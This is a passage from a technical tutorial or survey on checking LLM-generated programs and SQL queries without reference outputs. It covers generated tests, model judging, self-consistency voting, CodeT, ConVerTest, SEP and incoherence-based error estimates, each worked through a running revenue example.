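DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the researchers' own oracle on 89% of the test cases on average, Llama 3 on 87%, Qwen3-Coder on 84%, Gemma 3n on 71% and Mistral 7B on 66%. All five handled a time-zone bug perfectly and did worst on one that required choosing a number type based on the count of decimal digits. Ratings of how ambiguous or technical each requirement was didn't predict the results, but ten bugs are too few to rule out a connection.

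These figures may overstate how well the method works, because Ma and Eisty knew what each bug was when they wrote the requirement and so described exactly the behaviour that mattered. A real request may not mention that behaviour. Ma and Eisty's own oracle, written with full knowledge of the fix, agreed with the library on 96% of the cases.

### Judging an output instead of predicting it

A model can also judge an output after the candidate has run. It then doesn't have to reproduce the output exactly, and it can accept several correct forms, such as the same rows in a different order. As with properties, checking can be easier than calculating. For example, a customer with a single order of 60 can't have brought in 110. But the model could accept a plausible wrong figure, and each judgement applies to only one output, whereas an expected output can be used to check every later candidate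 without calling the model again.

Tambon and Papadakis use such judgements in a method they call TRAILS:

1. A model reads the request and describes up to three scenarios, for example customers with refunds or customers without orders. It also records the form of the input and anything else the program needs, such as temporary files.
2. For each scenario, the model writes inputs, and the software runs the candidate on them. If the candidate crashes, the model revises the input. It gets three attempts before the method skips the scenario.
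3. Within each scenario, the software removes inputs that execute the same lines of code and keeps at most three.
4. The software runs the candidate on the remaining inputs and records the outputs.
5. For each input, the model sees the request, the input and the output, but not the code. It reasons step by step and labels the output correct or incorrect.
6. The candidate's score is the share of outputs labelled correct. The method accepts the candidate if the score reaches a threshold, such as 0.8.

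The third step could remove the input that matters, an order with two refunds, because Candidate B runs the same lines whether an order has one refund or two.

The threshold of 0.8 allows for mistaken verdicts. Suppose the model labels each correct output as correct with 95% probability, independently of the others. If all nine outputs had to pass, the method would accept a correct program only 63% of the time. The threshold lets one of the nine fail, so the method accepts a correct program 93% of the time. But if only one input contains an order with two refunds, the method also accepts B, with a score of 8/9, even when the model correctly labels that output as wrong.

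The table compares TRAILS, at a threshold of 0.8, with a model that only read the request and the code. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Model | LiveCodeBench: reading the code | LiveCodeBench: TRAILS | CoCoClaNeL: reading the code | CoCoClaNeL: TRAILS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.612 | 0.661 | 0.186 | 0.246 |
| Devstral-Small | 0.463 | 0.508 | 0.212 | 0.261 |
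| Olmo 3.1 | 0.464 | 0.606 | 0.332 | 0.431 |

Both datasets contain programming-contest problems, but human contestants wrote the programs in CoCoClaNeL. TRAILS improved every score, although its verdicts on CoCoClaNeL were still often wrong. The researchers chose the threshold from these same results, so TRAILS might do less well on new problems. TRAILS also used 18,600 to 37,500 tokens per task, compared with 1,100 to 2,500 for reading the code. The experiment didn't have the same models predict the outputs, so it doesn't show whether judging is more accurate than predicting.

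TRAILS misses some faults because it discards inputs that crash the candidate program. One program, meant to find the fewest steps that turn one number into another, recursed endlessly whenever the first number was larger. TRAILS discarded every such input and evaluated the program only on cases it handled correctly. A tester can avoid this by keeping valid inputs that cause crashes and checking them separately. TRAILS misses other faults because none of the scenarios cover them. For example, one program considered only substrings that began at the first letter, and the model rarely produced tests for the others.

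### What generated tests leave unchecked

In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in what generated tests miss. Four models, each with four prompting strategies, wrote tests for 895 complex Java functions. About 72% of the 14,320 resulting tests were usable. Another 4% had the wrong expected output, even though the models had the source code, which the study treated as correct.

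The usable tests mostly covered normal cases. They included both true and false for more than 93% of the parameters that allow only those values. But they included a missing value (`null`) in only 34.8% of the cases where the parameter's type allowed one, an empty text or list in 38.8%, and a negative number in 23.8%. These figures may be somewhat low, because the analysis couldn't determine the value of 29.3% of the arguments. The functions may also not be meant to handle some of the untested values.

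Shi and colleagues then altered the functions to see whether the tests would detect the changes. The tests detected about 10% of removals of exception-handling code and 31% of removals of a `switch` statement's default branch, which handles values that no other branch covers. They detected 84% of the changes to returned values that they reached, but only 32.5% when the change replaced an object's contents with default values. Many tests apparently checked that an object existed without checking its contents.

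The gaps depend partly on the instructions. When GPT-5.4 planned its tests first, it covered 66% of the missing-value cases instead of 33%, but it had the source code to plan from. Planning made almost no difference in Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment, where the test writer did not have the code. For the March request, the tester can name the neglected cases: a customer without orders, which exposes C, an order without refunds, an order with several refunds, and a month without any orders.

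### Using generated tests in practice

The tester should ask a model for the tests before asking for the code, or in a new conversation that contains only the request and the form of the input and output. Tests requested at the end of the conversation that produced the program catch fewer faults. If the tester wants inputs that exercise particular parts of the code, one model can read the code and choose them, and another can predict the outputs without seeing the code. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) uses a similar division. It takes inputs on which a faulty and a correct program differ, and has a model write the expected outputs from the description.

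Examples in the request can help check the tests. If the shop's accountant supplies a worked case in which an April refund reduces March revenue, the tester can discard any generated test with a different answer for that case. The mismatch may also mean that the model misunderstood the rule, which would make its other refund tests suspect. Without examples, a person should work out a few of the expected outputs by hand, starting with the tests that the candidate fails. If a failed test is wrong, sending it straight back to the model for a repair can turn a correct program into a wrong one. When there are several candidates, scoring them and the tests against each other reduces reliance on any single test.

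The share of code that the tests execute is weak evidence of whether the program is correct. A test with one refund can run every line of candidate B. In experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues, tests written from the description alone executed an average of 95.7% to 99.2% of the lines, depending on the model, but missed three quarters of the faults.

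## Comparing many generated programs and choosing one

A model can write ten candidate programs for a request almost as easily as one. Even when nobody knows the correct output, a tester can run all ten on the same inputs and see where their outputs agree. *Self-consistency* means trusting the output that most of the candidates give. It requires only inputs to run them on, not expected outputs or properties to check.

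### Voting on outputs

For programs, the procedure has five steps:

1. Sample several candidates for the same request, with enough randomness that they can differ.
2. Run every candidate on the same inputs, which can be the user's own data or made-up tables.
3. Convert the outputs to a standard form, so that trivial differences don't count.
4. Group the candidates whose outputs match on every input.
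5. Return a member of the largest group.

The method relies on correct programs agreeing with each other more often than wrong ones do. If a request allows only one answer, all correct programs give the same output, however differently they are written, but wrong programs can give many different outputs. The right output can therefore be the most common without being the majority. Suppose each candidate has a 30% chance of giving the right output and a 7% chance of giving each of ten wrong ones. With enough candidates, the right output will almost always be the most common. The method fails when a single wrong output is more common than the right one.

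Suppose a model writes ten candidates for the March request. Five contain B's join, three work like A, one works like C and one like D.

| Candidates | Customer 1 | Customer 2 | Customer 3 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like B | 220 | 80 | 0 | 5 |
| Like A | 120 | 80 | 0 | 3 |
| Like C | 120 | 80 | no row | 1 |
| Like D | 150 | 80 | 0 | 1 |

B wins the vote, and if these shares reflect how often the model makes each mistake, generating more candidates only makes this wrong result more likely to win. A gets more votes than B in about 18% of samples of ten candidates, but in only about 1% of samples of a hundred.

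Suppose that order 101 had a single refund of 30 instead of two. A and B both report 120, 80 and 0, so they form one group of eight, and the vote produces the correct table. That is enough for a user who only wants this month's figures. But if the user wants to keep the program, a random pick from the group has a five-in-eight chance of being B, which will fail in the first month an order has two refunds.

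To choose a program for future use, the tester therefore needs inputs on which wrong programs behave differently, such as generated tables with several refunds per order. These inputs reveal the disagreement but don't show which program is correct. When they include an order with two refunds, the group of eight splits into five and three, and B wins again.

### When two outputs count as the same

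Three correct programs might sort their rows differently, call the second column `revenue`, `total` or `net`, and print customer 1's figure as 120, 120.0 or 119.99999999999999. Compared as raw text, these are three different outputs with one vote each. This short function puts them in one group:

```python
from collections import Counter

def normalise(rows):
    clean = [tuple(round(v, 2) if isinstance(v, float) else v for v in row)
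             for row in rows]
    return frozenset(Counter(clean).items())
```

The function ignores column names and row order, and rounds decimal numbers to two places. The columns must still be in the same order. If the request is for customers ranked by revenue, the row order is part of the answer, so the function should not ignore it.

Rounding works better than a tolerance for grouping values. If values less than 0.01 apart count as equal, 10.000 matches 10.008 and 10.008 matches 10.016, but 10.000 doesn't match 10.016, so the values can't be grouped consistently. Rounding always gives consistent groups, although it can separate nearly equal values on either side of a boundary, such as 0.12499 and 0.12501.

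The `Counter` counts repeated rows, while *SIRIUS-SQL* compares results as sets, which drop repeats. If a query uses B's join to list the order number and amount of each March order, order 101 appears twice, but the set of rows is the same as for the correct result.

Too much normalisation also hides errors. A rule that treats a missing customer as a customer with zero revenue would put C in A's group. Some differences are hard to classify, such as when a query returns extra columns like `Email2` and `Email3` that the question didn't require. *SIRIUS-SQL* removes these columns before the vote.

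### Combining the vote with generated tests

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CODET*, combined agreement among programs with generated tests. In their method, CodeT, the same model writes the candidates and, separately, a set of tests from the problem description. Software runs every candidate on every test and groups the candidates that pass exactly the same tests. Each group then gets the score

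number of programs in the group × number of tests they pass,

and CodeT returns a program from the group with the highest score. A wrong test does little harm if few programs pass it, and a wrong program does little harm if it passes few tests or has few others like it.

When the model code-davinci-002 generated 100 candidates for each HumanEval problem, a random choice was correct on 47.0% of the problems. Grouping candidates by their outputs alone, as the contest-programming system AlphaCode did, raised this to 55.1%, and CodeT raised it to 65.8%. For another model, CodeGen, grouping by outputs alone was slightly worse than a random choice (27.3% against 29.7%), while CodeT reached 36.7%.

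The method assumes that the model samples programs and tests independently and that two wrong programs rarely pass the same tests by chance. The March candidates violate the second assumption. Suppose the model writes five tests, all with correct expected outputs, and only one includes an order with two refunds. The five B programs pass four tests and score 5 × 4 = 20. The three A programs pass all five and score 3 × 5 = 15. B wins even though one of the tests exposes its fault. A would overtake B only if at least three of the five tests included an order with two refunds. If the model had also made B's mistake when writing the one test with two refunds, B would score 25 and A would score 12.

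CodeT can also group programs more coarsely than a method that compares outputs, because it records only whether each program passes a test. On an order of 60 with two refunds of 5, B returns 110 and D returns 60. Both fail the test, so CodeT needs another test to separate them.

#### Using the winning program to filter the tests

*Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026) presents ConVerTest, which reverses this approach by using the chosen program to decide which tests to keep.

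A model first writes *test stubs*, which contain an input and a function call but no expected output. It completes each stub several times, and the system keeps the most common completion. To produce the candidates, the model drafts a program, writes questions that probe it for errors, answers them, and revises the draft if the answers reveal a problem. The system then groups the programs as CodeT does, but scores each group by

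tests passed × √(number of programs).

The square root reduces the advantage of large groups. In the March example, B scores 4 × √5 ≈ 8.9 and A scores 5 × √3 ≈ 8.7, so B still wins narrowly. One more test with two refunds would raise A's score to 6 × √3 ≈ 10.4, putting it ahead of B. With CodeT's formula, B would still lead by 20 to 18.

Finally, ConVerTest labels a test valid if the winning program passes it, and discards the other tests. Taherkhani and colleagues tried this with three models on two sets of Python problems. The filter raised the share of tests that were valid from 51% to 77%, depending on the model and the problems, to between 84% and 91%. It kept 89% to 96% of the valid tests, and the share of planted faults that the tests caught fell by at most two percentage points. Without the questioning and revision of programs, the filter discarded more valid tests, and the line coverage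 of the remaining tests was 2 to 7 percentage points lower.

These averages don't show what happens when the wrong group wins. If B wins, ConVerTest labels the test with two refunds invalid and deletes it because B fails it. That test was the only evidence against B, which passes the other four. A tester using this method should read the discarded tests, especially those that a sizeable minority of candidates passed.

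### Searching for an input that separates two programs

Tests can distinguish two programs only if at least one test happens to use an input on which the programs' outputs differ. SEP, the method in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses a solver to search for such an input. It makes no further model calls once the candidate programs have been generated.

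SEP first runs every candidate on the public examples, the few sample inputs and expected outputs in the problem statement. It removes any candidate that crashes or gives an output different from the expected one. If the statement has no examples, SEP skips this step.

It then compares the surviving candidates two at a time. CrossHair, a symbolic execution tool for Python, turns each path through the two programs into conditions on the input. The solver Z3 looks for an input *x* that satisfies

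*C*(*x*) ∧ *PC*(*x*) ∧ *EOᵢ*(*x*) ≠ *EOⱼ*(*x*).

*C*(*x*) means the input *x* satisfies the limits in the problem statement, and *PC*(*x*) means it follows the path being examined. The last part means programs *i* and *j* have different outcomes on *x*. An outcome includes the returned value, any exception, and any change the program makes to its input.

SEP gives the limits on the input directly to the solver. Writing them into the programs as assertions would create paths on which an assertion fails, and the solver would waste time exploring those paths.

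If Z3 finds a suitable input, the two programs behave differently, which can be confirmed by running them on that input. If it finds none in time, SEP treats the programs as equivalent, although a longer search might have found a difference. Each search may take up to 15 seconds, with at most √15 (about 3.9) seconds on any one path.

Comparing every pair among ten candidates would take 45 comparisons. SEP avoids some of these by keeping one representative for each group. It compares each new candidate with the representatives, starting with the largest group. The candidate joins the first group whose representative the solver can't distinguish from it, or starts a new group otherwise. SEP returns the representative of the largest group. The result can depend on the order of the candidates, because the solver may find no difference between programs A and B or between B and C, even though A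 and C differ.

In one problem, the task was to find the largest product that can be formed from a list of 1 to 13 whole numbers between −9 and 9. All ten candidates passed the public examples, but the solver found that the first program returned 0 and the second returned 1 for the list 0, 0, −1. SEP divided the candidates into four groups, and all seven programs in the largest group were correct.

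#### How much the solver adds

Cho and colleagues tested SEP with seven fairly small models, each writing ten candidates per problem. They compared it with CodeT and with SRank, a 2024 method that also groups programs using generated tests but considers how much the groups' behaviour overlaps. The table gives the average share of problems for which each method chose a correct program. HumanEval+ is HumanEval with more tests.

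| How the program is chosen | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.754 | 0.565 |
| By asking the model to pick one | 0.761 | 0.569 |
| CodeT | 0.793 | 0.611 |
| SRank | 0.798 | 0.613 |
| SEP without public examples | 0.781 | 0.607 |
| SEP | 0.826 | 0.647 |
| Best possible choice | 0.873 | 0.704 |

A perfect selector would choose a correct program whenever at least one of the ten candidates is correct. SEP closes about 60% of the accuracy gap between random choice and perfect selection, while CodeT closes about a third. Without the public examples as a filter, SEP does slightly worse than both CodeT and SRank. Cho and colleagues don't mention such a filter when describing those two methods, so SEP's lead may come more from the examples than from the solver.

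The public examples are reference outputs, though few, and a user with a new request may have none. Examples help most when many programs share the same mistake. Filtering with them reduced the number of cases in which most programs in the largest group were wrong from 64 to 35 on HumanEval+ and from 151 to 78 on LiveCodeBench. For the March request, one worked example of an order with two refunds would remove all five B programs and D. A would then win by three votes to one, which would almost never happen if the user generated ninety more candidates instead.

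Many mistakes in the individual comparisons seem to have little effect on the vote. On LiveCodeBench, giving the solver the limits on the input raised the accuracy of these comparisons from 0.721 to 0.866, but the share of correct final choices rose only from 0.646 to 0.647. Across all experiments, in 505 (5.6%) of the 8,969 cases with at least two correct candidates, the largest group was mostly wrong or contained a correct program but had a wrong representative.

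With ten candidates per problem, the solver ran on an ordinary desktop processor and took an average of 21 minutes for all 164 HumanEval+ problems and 43 minutes for 438 LiveCodeBench problems. Generating CodeT's tests took an average of 3 hours for HumanEval+ and 11 hours for LiveCodeBench on a much more expensive graphics processor, though two slow models account for most of the HumanEval+ time.

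SEP works only on functions whose inputs have declared types. Cho and colleagues left out 611 of LiveCodeBench's 1,055 problems because the programs for those problems read their input as raw text. A March program that joins tables inside a database would differ even more from what they tested.

### Voting on the results of database queries

Candidate SQL queries already share an input, the database. Software runs each query on it, groups the queries that return the same result, and returns one from the largest group. For a one-off question, the software doesn't need to generate other data, because the user only wants the answer for this database.

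Plain voting helps strong models only a little. *RETOOLSQL* (Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write SQL and sampled 16 queries for each of the 1,534 development questions in BIRD. Voting raised accuracy from 73.66% to 74.12% for one version of the model and from 74.32% to 74.77% for another, a gain of about seven questions each time. For the first version, at least one of the 16 queries was correct on 77.2% of the questions, which is the accuracy a perfect selector would have reached.

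Kakkar and colleagues found that when the model couldn't answer a question, most of its queries used the same wrong formulation, although they justify the vote with the usual argument that wrong queries differ from one another. The 16 queries contained only 3.37 different texts on average. A smaller model averaged 6.31 different texts and gained more from voting, which raised its accuracy from 68.45% to 70.73%, but it was still less accurate than the larger model.

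Using several models is one way to get more varied candidates. Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *LLM-BASED SQL GENERATION*, cite an earlier system, PET-SQL, for which voting within one model added 0.8 points and voting across models added up to 6.9. Their own method gives each model's vote a weight and lowers it after each mistake, but detecting mistakes requires known answers. Without them, the weights can depend only on whether a query runs, so B's query would not be penalized because it runs without error.

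#### Counting agreement cell by cell

A vote on whole results gives a nearly correct table no credit. C's table has the right figure for customer 1, but because it lacks a row, it adds nothing to A's total. *SIRIUS-SQL* therefore breaks each result into cells. If *T*(*c*) is the set of cells in candidate *c*'s result, and *f*(*t*) is the number of candidates whose results contain cell *t*, the candidate's score is

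*S*(*c*) = (1/|*T*(*c*)|) Σ*ₜ*∈*T*(*c*) *f*(*t*),

where a blank cell adds nothing to the sum but still counts in |*T*(*c*)|.

In the vote with five B, three A, one C and one D, suppose the software matches rows by customer. The values in A's six cells appear in 10, 4, 10, 10, 9 and 9 of the ten results. The 4 is the count for the figure 120, which is also in C. B still wins, with a score of 53/6 ≈ 8.83 to A's 52/6 ≈ 8.67, but the match with C has nearly closed the gap.

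The average also has a weakness, because it doesn't penalize a candidate for omitting a disputed row. If one of the five B programs had been another C, the scores would be 8.50 for A, 8.33 for B and 8.75 for C. C would win because it omits the two cells for customer 3, which appear in only 8 results each and would lower its average to 8.50 if included.

In practice, the refinement made almost no difference. *SIRIUS-SQL* compared several selectors on BIRD, giving each the same set of up to 32 queries per question from two models.

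| Selector | Accuracy on BIRD |
|---|---|
| Vote on whole results | 74.97% |
| Cell-level agreement | 75.03% |
| A model that compares queries in pairs | 74.32% |
| Cell-level agreement plus pairwise comparison | 75.68% |
| The same with a tie-breaker | 75.88% |

Cell-level agreement gave one more correct answer than the vote on whole results. Pairwise comparison was the weakest selector on its own, but adding it to cell-level agreement gave another ten correct answers, presumably because their errors differ. The comparison model had been trained on pairs of BIRD queries labelled right or wrong, so a tester without such data might gain less. The tie-breaker, which favours a query structure that several models or prompts produced, added three correct answers.

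The choice of generators mattered more. With Qwen3-Coder as the second model, *SIRIUS-SQL* reached 74.51%, compared with 72.08% or 73.27% when the same total number of queries came from only one of the two models.

#### Reviewing only the close votes

The size of the winning group indicates how far to trust it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeepEye-SQL*, define a result's confidence as the share of all candidates that return it. On BIRD, this confidence and the actual accuracy had a correlation of 0.954. Their system accepts the leading result at once if its confidence is above 0.6. Otherwise, a model compares a query from the largest group with one from the second largest, three times, and the majority verdict counts. The prompt tells the model which query has more support and instructs it to prefer that one unless the other's logic is demonstrably better. Each query's final score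 is

confidence × share of comparisons won.

In the March vote, B's confidence is 0.5, so the system would review B and A. With only two finalists, the loser wins no comparisons and scores zero, so the model's verdict determines the winner regardless of the vote. A would win if the model detected that B's join repeats an order. With seven B programs out of ten, the system would skip the review.

This procedure improved on plain voting by 0.7 to 1.0 points on BIRD, depending on the model. In the best configuration, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 73.5%. The threshold of 0.6 was the best one on these same questions, so the gain may be slightly overstated, but accuracy stayed above 73.0% for every threshold from 0.4 to 1.0. Li and colleagues also removed other parts of the system one at a time. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points without the generator that learns from similar solved questions and by 2.1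 without the checks and revisions before the vote, compared with 0.8 when they returned to plain voting. At least one candidate was correct for 81.6% of the questions, so the procedure still passed over a correct candidate on about 8% of them all.

#### What happens to empty results

Before counting the votes, Kakkar and colleagues discard queries that return no rows. *SIRIUS-SQL* gives such queries an agreement score of zero. Either rule can overturn an almost unanimous vote. In the earlier example, which asks which customers brought in more than 200 in March, the right answer is an empty table. If nine candidates calculate revenue like A and correctly return no rows, while one calculates it like B, discarding the empty results leaves only the wrong candidate.

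The published experiments don't measure how often rejecting an empty result discards a correct answer. In one *SIRIUS-SQL* ablation, the system dropped every query that had failed, timed out or returned nothing, instead of trying to repair it. Accuracy fell from 75.03% to 74.77%, a loss of four questions. But the full system rejects empty results too, so the 0.26-point drop only shows what repairing all three kinds of failure contributes. The problem wouldn't show up anyway on a benchmark whose correct answers nearly all contain rows. It is safer to treat an empty table like any other result.

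## Estimating the error rate from disagreement

The candidates' outputs give some information about how often the model gets the request wrong, which the winner of a vote doesn't show. If two candidates give different outputs for the same input, at least one is wrong, so frequent disagreement means frequent error, but frequent agreement is harder to interpret.

### A lower limit on the error

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned this observation into an inequality. (The published version of their work is *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*.) Draw two programs *P*₁ and *P*₂ independently from a model for the same request, and draw an input *X* from the inputs that the program is likely to receive in use. *Incoherence* is the probability that the two outputs differ:

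*I* = Pr[*P*₁(*X*) ≠ *P*₂(*X*)].

If *f* is a correct program, the *error* is the probability that one generated program gives a wrong output:

*E* = Pr[*P*₁(*X*) ≠ *f*(*X*)].

The tester needs *f* to measure *E*, but can estimate *I* just by running candidates. The two are related by

*I* ≤ 2*E*.

If *P*₁ and *P*₂ give different outputs on *X*, they can't both match *f*(*X*), so at least one of them is wrong. The probability of a disagreement is therefore at most the probability that *P*₁ is wrong plus the probability that *P*₂ is wrong. Each of these is *E*, so the probability of a disagreement is at most 2*E*.

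In the vote on the March request, five candidates worked like B, three like A, one like C and one like D. Two candidates drawn at random agree with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.36, so *I* = 0.64 and *E* must be at least 0.32. *E* is actually 0.7, because only the three candidates like A are right. If all ten candidates were like B, *I* would be 0 and *E* would be 1. The inequality sets only a lower limit on the error, so even perfect agreement doesn't prove that a program is correct.

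The vote shares give a better limit here. At most one of the four outputs can be right, and the most common one comes from half of the candidates, so at least half of the candidates are wrong. The tester can repeat this for other inputs and average the results.

Both *I* and *E* depend on the choice of inputs. If order 101 had a single refund of 30, *I* would fall to 0.34 and *E* to 0.2, but these figures wouldn't apply to months in which an order has several refunds.

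### How many comparisons it takes

Suppose the tester makes *n* comparisons, each with two new programs and a new input, and finds no disagreement. If *I* were greater than *ε*, the probability of this result would be less than (1 − *ε*)*ⁿ*. To rule out such a value with confidence 1 − *δ*, the tester needs

*n* = ⌈log *δ* / log(1 − *ε*)⌉

comparisons. For *ε* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0.05, that is 299. After 299 comparisons without a disagreement, *I* is at most 0.01 with 95% confidence.

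Estimating *I* to within *ε* takes more comparisons, namely ⌈log(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)⌉. At 95% confidence, this is 738 for a margin of 0.05 and 18,445 for a margin of 0.01.

If each comparison uses two new programs, 299 comparisons require 598 programs for one request. To save money, Valentin and colleagues generate ten programs once and draw a random pair for each input. The guarantee then covers only those ten programs, not everything the model might write. If a quarter of the model's programs behaved differently from the rest, all ten programs would still agree about 6% of the time, no matter how many inputs the tester tried.

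Richter and Papadakis (2026) say in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* that about 300 programs per task are needed to bring the risk of missing another behaviour below 1%, with 95% confidence. They estimate that this would cost over $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 378 tasks from the MBPP benchmark, compared with about $13 for ten programs per task.

Reusing the programs also makes the estimate slightly too low. One random pair in ten consists of the same program twice, and a program with no random element never disagrees with itself. The tester can avoid this by comparing each candidate only with the others. Once every candidate has run on every input, comparing all 45 pairs requires no further runs:

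```python
from itertools import combinations

def incoherence(outputs):
    # outputs[i][k] is the normalised output of candidate i on input k
    pairs = list(combinations(outputs, 2))
    differ = sum(a != b for p, q in pairs for a, b in zip(p, q))
    return differ / (len(pairs) * len(outputs[0]))
```

For the March vote, 32 of the 45 pairs disagree, so the function returns 0.71 instead of 0.64. The proof also works for these pairs, so the lower limit on the error rises from 0.32 to 0.36.

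### The experiment with 16 models

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on 164 tasks from HumanEval and 426 from MBPP, with ten programs and 1,000 mutated inputs per task. Each task came with a correct program, so they could measure the error as well as the incoherence.

| Average over the 16 models | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 10.5% | 30.1% |
| Incoherence | 5.6% | 12.0% |
| Detection rate | 66% | 69% |
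| Error on tasks without any disagreement | 5% | 19% |

The *detection rate* is the share of tasks with at least one wrong candidate on which the candidates disagreed. The abstract describes this as identifying about two thirds of incorrect *programs*, but the rate counts tasks. A task counts as detected if nine candidates are right and one is wrong, but not if all ten are wrong in the same way. Disagreement doesn't show which candidates are wrong, so a tester still has to check the one chosen by the vote.

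The results varied widely between models. On HumanEval, the detection rate was 92% for the small model LLaMA 3.1 8B but only 30% for Claude 4 Opus. Claude 4 Opus had an average error of 6.3% on all tasks and 6.0% on tasks without disagreement, so agreement among its programs was almost no evidence that they were right. Some other accurate models were easier to check. DeepSeek-Coder R1, for example, had an error of 7.2% and a detection rate of 75%.

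The researchers also varied GPT-4o's settings one at a time, including the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's output is.

| Setting | Detection rate, HumanEval | Detection rate, MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 programs | 33% | 40% |
| 10 programs | 70% | 72% |
| 50 programs | 82% | 81% |
| Temperature 0.2 | 56% | 54% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 76% | 81% |
| 100 inputs | 66% | 68% |
| 10,000 inputs | 72% | 74% |

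A second program reveals at least a third of the tasks with errors. Going from ten programs to fifty raises that share by about ten percentage points but takes five times as much computation, while raising the temperature takes almost no extra computation. But part of the gain from a higher temperature may be illusory, because more randomness can cause extra mistakes in individual programs, and these are easier to detect than a mistake the model makes every time.

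### When correct programs disagree

According to Valentin and colleagues, a method based on incoherence never produces false positives. This follows from the inequality, since *I* must be 0 if *E* is 0. But the proof assumes that every input has exactly one correct output, and many requests don't meet this condition.

Programs can disagree even when their answers are all acceptable. If the shop asks for its best customer in March and two customers are tied, one program may name the first and another the second. Mutated inputs can cause the same problem, for example when one program ignores a refund on a nonexistent order and another stops with an error. Normalising the outputs can't resolve these disagreements.

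The experiment couldn't have found any false positives, because it counted every output that differed from the benchmark program's output as an error. That standard can be arbitrary. Richter and Papadakis describe an MBPP task that asks for the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and strings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, whole or decimal, but the benchmark expected the largest whole number. If the candidates had split between these readings, their disagreement would have shown that the request was unclear, not that any of the programs was badly written.

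False alarms also occur when the request has only one right answer. A tester who rejects the chosen program whenever any two candidates disagree will reject some correct programs, including candidate A.

### Do the rankings hold for harder problems?

Valentin and colleagues also ranked the models twice, by the share of tasks with any error and by the share with any disagreement. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.94 on HumanEval and 0.92 on MBPP, where 1 means the same order. They conclude that disagreement can be used to compare models reliably without correct solutions.

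The result depends on how the models are ranked. If they are ranked by average error and by average incoherence instead, the figures in the extended version give a correlation between the two rankings of 0.88 on HumanEval but only 0.57 on MBPP. LLaMA 4 Maverick ranks third on MBPP by incoherence but eleventh by error, because its programs often agreed on a wrong output.

Agreement on wrong answers is more common on harder problems. Richter and Papadakis had three models write ten programs per task and counted the tasks on which all ten behaved identically and were wrong. These made up just over 3% of HumanEval, 10–16% of MBPP and 18–32% of the contest problems in LiveCodeBench. Using more programs reduced the share. With GPT-4.1-mini on LiveCodeBench, it fell from 52.2% for five programs to 32.4% for ten and 26.4% for 25.

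They also tested the models on a version of LiveCodeBench with less precise problem statements. Their figures allow a small comparison of rankings on difficult tasks.

| Model | Correct at the first attempt | Tasks with a disagreement among ten programs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.5% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 25.2% | 46.7% |

The model whose programs disagreed most often was also the most accurate, so ranking the models by incoherence would reverse their true order. Three models are too few to show that this is typical, but the result is a good reason not to rely on the rankings from the easier benchmarks. All ten of GPT-4.1-mini's programs agreed on 53.3% of the problems, and they agreed on a wrong answer on 31.9% of all problems, so when they agreed they were wrong more often than right.

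Disagreement works better for comparing tasks for a single model. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026) tests several measures of disagreement on LiveCodeBench with four models. It reports the *AUROC*, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

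Their own measure, semantic distance entropy or SDE, groups candidates that behave identically on all inputs. If *pᵢ* is the share of candidates in group *i*, and *dᵢⱼ* is the average difference between the outputs of groups *i* and *j*, then

SDE = Σ*ᵢ*<*ⱼ* *pᵢ* *pⱼ* *dᵢⱼ*.

Two normal outputs have a difference of 0 if they are equal and 1 if they aren't. If only one program stops with an error, the difference is 1. If both do, it is 0.8 for different types of error and 0.6 for the same type.

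SDE reached an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.83, compared with 0.53 to 0.69 for incoherence. He and colleagues attribute the improvement to measuring how strongly programs disagree, whereas earlier methods record only whether they disagree. But incoherence, as Valentin and colleagues define it, already accounts for the share of inputs on which two programs differ. When no program stops with an error, SDE is exactly half of incoherence, which makes it 0.32 for the March vote. Halving every score can't change the AUROC, so the gap must come from something else, such as the treatment of errors, the choice of inputs, or the way He and colleagues ran the older method. Some of their published scores for two different models are also identical to four decimal places, so the analysis may contain a mistake.

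A second version, DSDE, measures only how much the other candidates differ from the one the user would receive. It did slightly better than SDE, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.84. In the March vote, however, DSDE would be 0.7 if the user received A and 0.5 if the user received B, so A, the correct program, would appear less reliable.

Scores were lower on BigCodeBench, whose tasks use software libraries and often allow several valid outputs. Exact comparison treated some valid programs as different, so He and colleagues instead grouped programs by which conditions from the specification they satisfied. Even with this change, DSDE reached only 0.668.

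### Semantic entropy

Another measure, *semantic entropy*, comes from research on detecting false statements in text. It uses the shares of the groups but ignores how far apart they are:

*H* = −Σ*ⱼ* *pⱼ* log *pⱼ*.

For the March vote, *H* is about 1.17 with natural logarithms. It is 0 if all candidates belong to one group, whether they are right or wrong. If A and B differ on just one of 1,000 inputs, semantic entropy puts them in separate groups, just as it would if they differed on every input, while their disagreement adds very little to incoherence. Semantic entropy also has no counterpart to *I* ≤ 2*E*, so a value of 1.17 doesn't give a minimum error rate.

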